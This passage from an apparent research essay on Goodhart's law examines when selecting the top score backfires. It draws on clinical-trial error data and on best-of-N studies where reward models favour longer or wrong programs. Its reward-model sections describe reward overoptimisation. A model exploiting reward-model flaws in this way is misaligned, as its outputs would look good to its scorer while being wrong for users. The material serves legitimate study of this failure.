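Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption and that real cases violate it. When people rate research plans, for example, more ambitious plans vary more in value and are also harder to judge. A LessWrong reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found the assumption implausible for the cases that usually worry people. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well but be hopeless at judging one full of superhumanly clever manipulation, and the reviewer didn't expect that kind of error to behave like independent noise. This is a fair objection to applying the theorems widely, but it describes an extremal or adversarial failure, and the theorems are about the regressional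 form.

If noise is independent of quality, the options that score above a threshold are also never worse on average than a random pick, a guarantee that doesn't hold without independence. For any given amount of noise, an option passes the threshold only if its quality exceeds some level, and requiring a minimum quality can't lower the average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow quality and noise to be correlated. If both are normal with mean 0, quality has variance a, noise has variance b, and their covariance is c, then for a high threshold t

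E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is Neyman's 0.5. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, it is −1/6, so each extra point of score lowers expected quality by a sixth of a point, and the best choice is the option with the lowest score, even though the noise is normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result only for quality that varies more than the noise, which excludes this case, but the fraction is the ordinary regression slope for any two normal variables of this kind. Their restriction guarantees a positive slope because it prevents the covariance from being negative enough to outweigh a.

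They also give a heavy-tailed example in which selection drives average quality to its minimum. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low-quality options tend to have much larger errors. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², options scoring above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, the average drops to about 0.000001, the opposite of the effect a lighter tail has when error is independent of quality.

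In both examples the scores are biased, since worse options get more flattering errors on average. Neyman's trials are unbiased, which excludes these cases, but unbiased noise can still be larger for some options than for others. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is standard normal and the noise has standard deviation 2 for options with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. If every option had the same normal noise, expected quality would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. In their case it stays bounded, because an excellent option gets a very high score only if its quality is equally high, and such options are outnumbered by mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because with normal noise the mediocre options that get very high scores are mostly those with quality near 1.

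Picking the top scorer can also be worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is normal and its level depends on quality, an option with an extreme score most likely has whichever quality comes with the most noise. Suppose half the options are good, with quality 1 and a noise level of 1, and half are bad, with quality 0 and a noise level of 2. The chance that an option is good peaks at about 70 percent, for a score of 1.3. It falls to 45 percent at a score of 3 and to less than 2 percent at a score of 5.

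This also qualifies Roger's finding that proportional noise makes the top studies trustworthy. Noise proportional to the size of a treatment's effect is large for very harmful treatments as well as very good ones. When the worst treatment does more harm than the best one does good, the highest scores come from the worst treatment.

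## What has been measured in scientific studies and AI reward models

Whether quality or noise has the fatter tail is partly an empirical question, and there is data on both the noise and the effects. Tadepalli expected trial noise to be normal, because of the central limit theorem, and the best interventions to be far better than average. Neyman doubted that readers know the true standard error. Tadepalli also argued that the causes of noise, such as who happens to enrol, are similar across interventions, and that a trial's standard error shrinks as the trial gets bigger.

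### How often repeated measurements disagree

When several teams measure the same quantity, the differences between their results show whether their stated standard errors were right. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the pair's combined standard error, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two stated standard errors.

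| Difference, in combined standard errors | Expected if errors are normal | Medicine | Particle physics | Nuclear physics | Between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 18% | 16% | 16% | 35% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 23% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 12% |
| More than 10 | practically 0 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.2% |

The medical data came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials on a question. One pair of results in 50 disagreed by more than 5 combined standard errors, about 35,000 times the rate expected under a normal distribution. Student-t distributions fitted the errors best, and in medicine the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x²·⁸. The medical researchers had the typical size of their errors about right but underestimated the extreme errors.

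Large disagreements usually come from errors that don't average out, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply to them. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one. It took eight years to find the cause, a faulty assumption about part of the apparatus. Publication bias is a poor explanation for the fat tails, because if errors were normal, millions of studies would have to go unpublished for each false result at 5 standard errors.

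Bailey, much like Neyman's academic, models the errors as normal noise whose level is unknown, but also explains the shape of their distribution. Researchers check their results for consistency and catch large hidden errors more often than small ones, but few of the checks are truly independent, so some large errors remain. The resulting mix of normal curves is close to a Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom.

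The medical figures partly reflect real differences between patients. The largest disagreement was about fever after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, where the trials had studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently. Such differences aren't errors in the result of any one trial, but a health department that wants to use the treatment somewhere else has to allow for them as it would for noise.

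Repeated studies show the same pattern. *Not Normal* reports that 31 percent of 87 pairs of original and repeated psychology studies differed by more than 2 combined standard errors, and 2.3 percent by more than 5. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* reports that, in 87 pairs from two replication projects, the repeated studies tended to find smaller effects than the originals, and the paired results differed by more than their standard errors can explain.

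Very careful work can make the tails thinner. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as masses and lengths, their errors had about 10 degrees of freedom, which is much closer to a normal distribution. The errors in the same laboratories' chemical measurements had about 2 degrees of freedom.

### What the Cochrane trials suggest about effects

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, studied the spread of effects in 23,747 Cochrane trials. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. If the standard error is right, the z-value is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the z-values, all centred on zero but with different widths.

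Jan Christian Refsgaard mentioned this work in a comment on Neyman's essay. He wrote that a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tail falls only as 1/x, fits the Cochrane effects very well. This implies shrinking small standardised effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

Another commenter pointed to Tweedie's formula, which shows why. When the noise is normal with a known level σ,

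expected quality = P + σ² · (slope of the log density of scores at P)

This uses only the distribution of the scores, which anyone can observe. In Neyman's first example the slope is −P/2, so half the score remains. With a Cauchy tail, the density of scores falls as 1/P² and the slope is about −2/P, so the deduction shrinks as the score rises. If the true effects follow a Cauchy distribution, with half of them within one standard error of zero, the expected true effect is about 53 percent of the z-value when the z-value is near 0, 64 percent when it is 2, 91 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 10.

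How much to discount a result also depends on the kind of trial that produced it. Van Zwet and Gelman, in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), looked at 178 late-stage trials that compared a drug with a placebo. When a result from such a trial is just statistically significant (a z-value of 1.96), the true effect is expected to be about 87 percent of the measured effect, and the chance that it has the opposite sign is about 3 percent.

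This seems to favour Tadepalli, but a small effect can have a large z-value if it is measured precisely. In Refsgaard's example, one study finds that breastfeeding makes people four times richer, with a standard error so large that the z-value is only 2. Another finds that it makes them 1 percent richer, with a standard error of 0.01 percent, so the z-value is 100. The reader should believe the second estimate almost entirely but shrink the first heavily. Large trials also produce larger z-values for the same effect, so a mixture of trial sizes could fatten the tail of the z-values even if true quality were normally distributed.

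A more serious problem is that the method assumes the noise is normal. *How large should the next study be?*, which uses 45,955 Cochrane results, states that it assumes unbiased, normal estimates with known standard errors. Under that assumption, any extreme z-value has to come from a large true effect. If some trials have much larger errors than they report, as Bailey's data suggest, the method counts those errors as effects. Adding more trials can't separate the two if each trial provides only one result.

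The data also lack the far tail, because van Zwet's group excluded trials with z-values of 20 or more, according to *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials*. So the two fits can be close for most trials and still differ at the extremes, where the Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed and a mixture of four normal distributions is light-tailed.

Selective publication seems to be a smaller worry. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed 23,551 of the Cochrane z-values with a method that allows for it. The estimates were consistent with no selective reporting, but also with a moderate amount. Allowing for selection meant keeping only 6,119 of the results, and it usually gave much wider ranges.

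Tadepalli therefore has good reason to doubt that standardised effects follow one normal curve, but the central limit theorem doesn't establish that the noise is normally distributed. Bailey's comparisons can detect errors that the Cochrane method can't, but only for quantities that at least five teams have measured. They can't be applied to a single trial of a new treatment, which is the case Neyman warns about.

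### The tails of two early reward models

A developer who uses a reward model for best-of-N selection faces the same problem Neyman describes. In mathematics and programming, though, researchers can check which answers are correct, so unlike the health director, they can see the true quality of what they selected.

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have the heavy tails that are a problem according to their theorems. They had two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Starling also scored 16,000 passages written by the chat model Llama. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on the random strings, which were ambiguous. An automated search for text that Starling would score highly reached only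 modest scores, and Llama would almost never write the text it found.

This result was somewhat reassuring about two models that are now old. But Kwa and colleagues measured only the scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. They also didn't check whether the highest-scoring answers were any good.

### When wrong answers vary more

Even when scores are normally distributed, best-of-N can favour wrong answers if their scores vary more than those of correct answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked for this pattern in 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had higher average scores in all 18 groups summarised in the paper, and wrong answers had the larger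 variance in 16 of them. Both were true in about 71 percent of individual cases.

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). For small n the higher mean of the correct answers matters most. As n grows, the wider spread of the wrong answers matters more, and the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when

n* = exp((gap in means)² / (2 · (gap in standard deviations)²))

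If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* = exp(1/0.5), or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.3, n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 260. A difference of 0.1 in standard deviation gives about 5 × 10²¹, far more answers than anyone will draw.

Yano and colleagues say n* gives only the rough scale of the best N, and it can be far off. Suppose half the answers are correct and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the exact best N is 5, close to the formula's 7. If it is 1.3, accuracy peaks at about 71 percent near N = 15 and falls to 64 percent by N = 260, the formula's value. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is only roughly true. For one reward model, scores passed a test for normality in 45 percent of the sets of correct answers and 23 percent of the sets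 of wrong ones.

Selection still helped overall. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, average accuracy over all the problems rose from 31.5 percent at N = 32 to 34.3 percent at N = 8,192. In the cases where Yano and colleagues found that selection backfired, average accuracy fell from 19 percent to 6 percent, but those cases were chosen because they showed a decline. Some of the decline may also be bad luck, because the result for each problem at N = 8,192 depends on a handful of top-scoring answers out of 10,000.

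They also tried a rule that stops sampling early. It fits two normal curves to the scores, assumes that the curve with the higher average represents correct answers, and stops once N passes the estimated n*. Correct answers did have the higher average in 89 percent of cases. In the cases that backfired, the rule raised final accuracy from 6 to 12 percent with the same reward model, and it cut sampling by about a third across all the problems.

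### Where best-of-N got worse

Gui and colleagues ran the same kind of test on simulated and real answers. Their main simulation combined nine kinds of noise with six levels of correlation between score and quality, giving 54 settings, and went up to N = 512. Quality eventually declined in the 24 settings where the noise had a Student-t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, regardless of correlation. A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed noise, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved peak quality from N = 12 to N = 32.

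With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average. The simulation confirms the theorems where their assumptions hold, but it can't show what kind of noise real reward models have.

In a test with real models, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and each of 1,319 school-level problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question visible and once without it, which made 16 conditions. Accuracy clearly declined as N grew in only one of them. When a reward model called Tulu scored the MATH-500 answers without seeing the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

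In the condition without the question, the answer also appeared as though the user had written it. When Gui and colleagues restored the usual format and replaced the question with a note saying it was omitted, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing question doesn't fully explain it. The failure may come from an input format the reward model wasn't built for, and a developer who uses the model normally might never see it.

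The broadest test used public collections of answers written by four language models, with 32 answers per question. Thirteen reward models scored answers to five kinds of task, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six of these, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than an average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Only one showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy, which peaked at N = 2 and dropped 5.9 points by N = 32.

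For four of the six reward models, picking at random was better than any amount of selection by score. The worst lost 17 points by N = 32. These four models scored a wrong program above a correct one more than half the time, so their scores were unreliable for this task in general, not just at the extremes. An ordinary test of how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one predicted the failures nearly as well as the paper's special test of the top scores.

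The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors. The reward model whose accuracy rose and then fell was good at picking among programs written by Meta's Llama 3 but bad at picking among those written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that does well on one language model's answers may therefore fail on another's.

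Failures were rare here, while Yano and colleagues found the warning pattern in most of their cases. The two results are compatible because a wider spread among wrong answers predicts a decline at some N, which may be far beyond 32, and because averaging over many questions can hide declines on a few of them.

Even the largest of these collections can't show that a much larger N is safe. A language model might write a particular kind of wrong answer once in 100,000 tries, and the reward model might score it above everything else. A pool of 10,000 answers would then contain no such answer about 90 percent of the time, but best-of-N with N = 100,000 would select one about 63 percent of the time.
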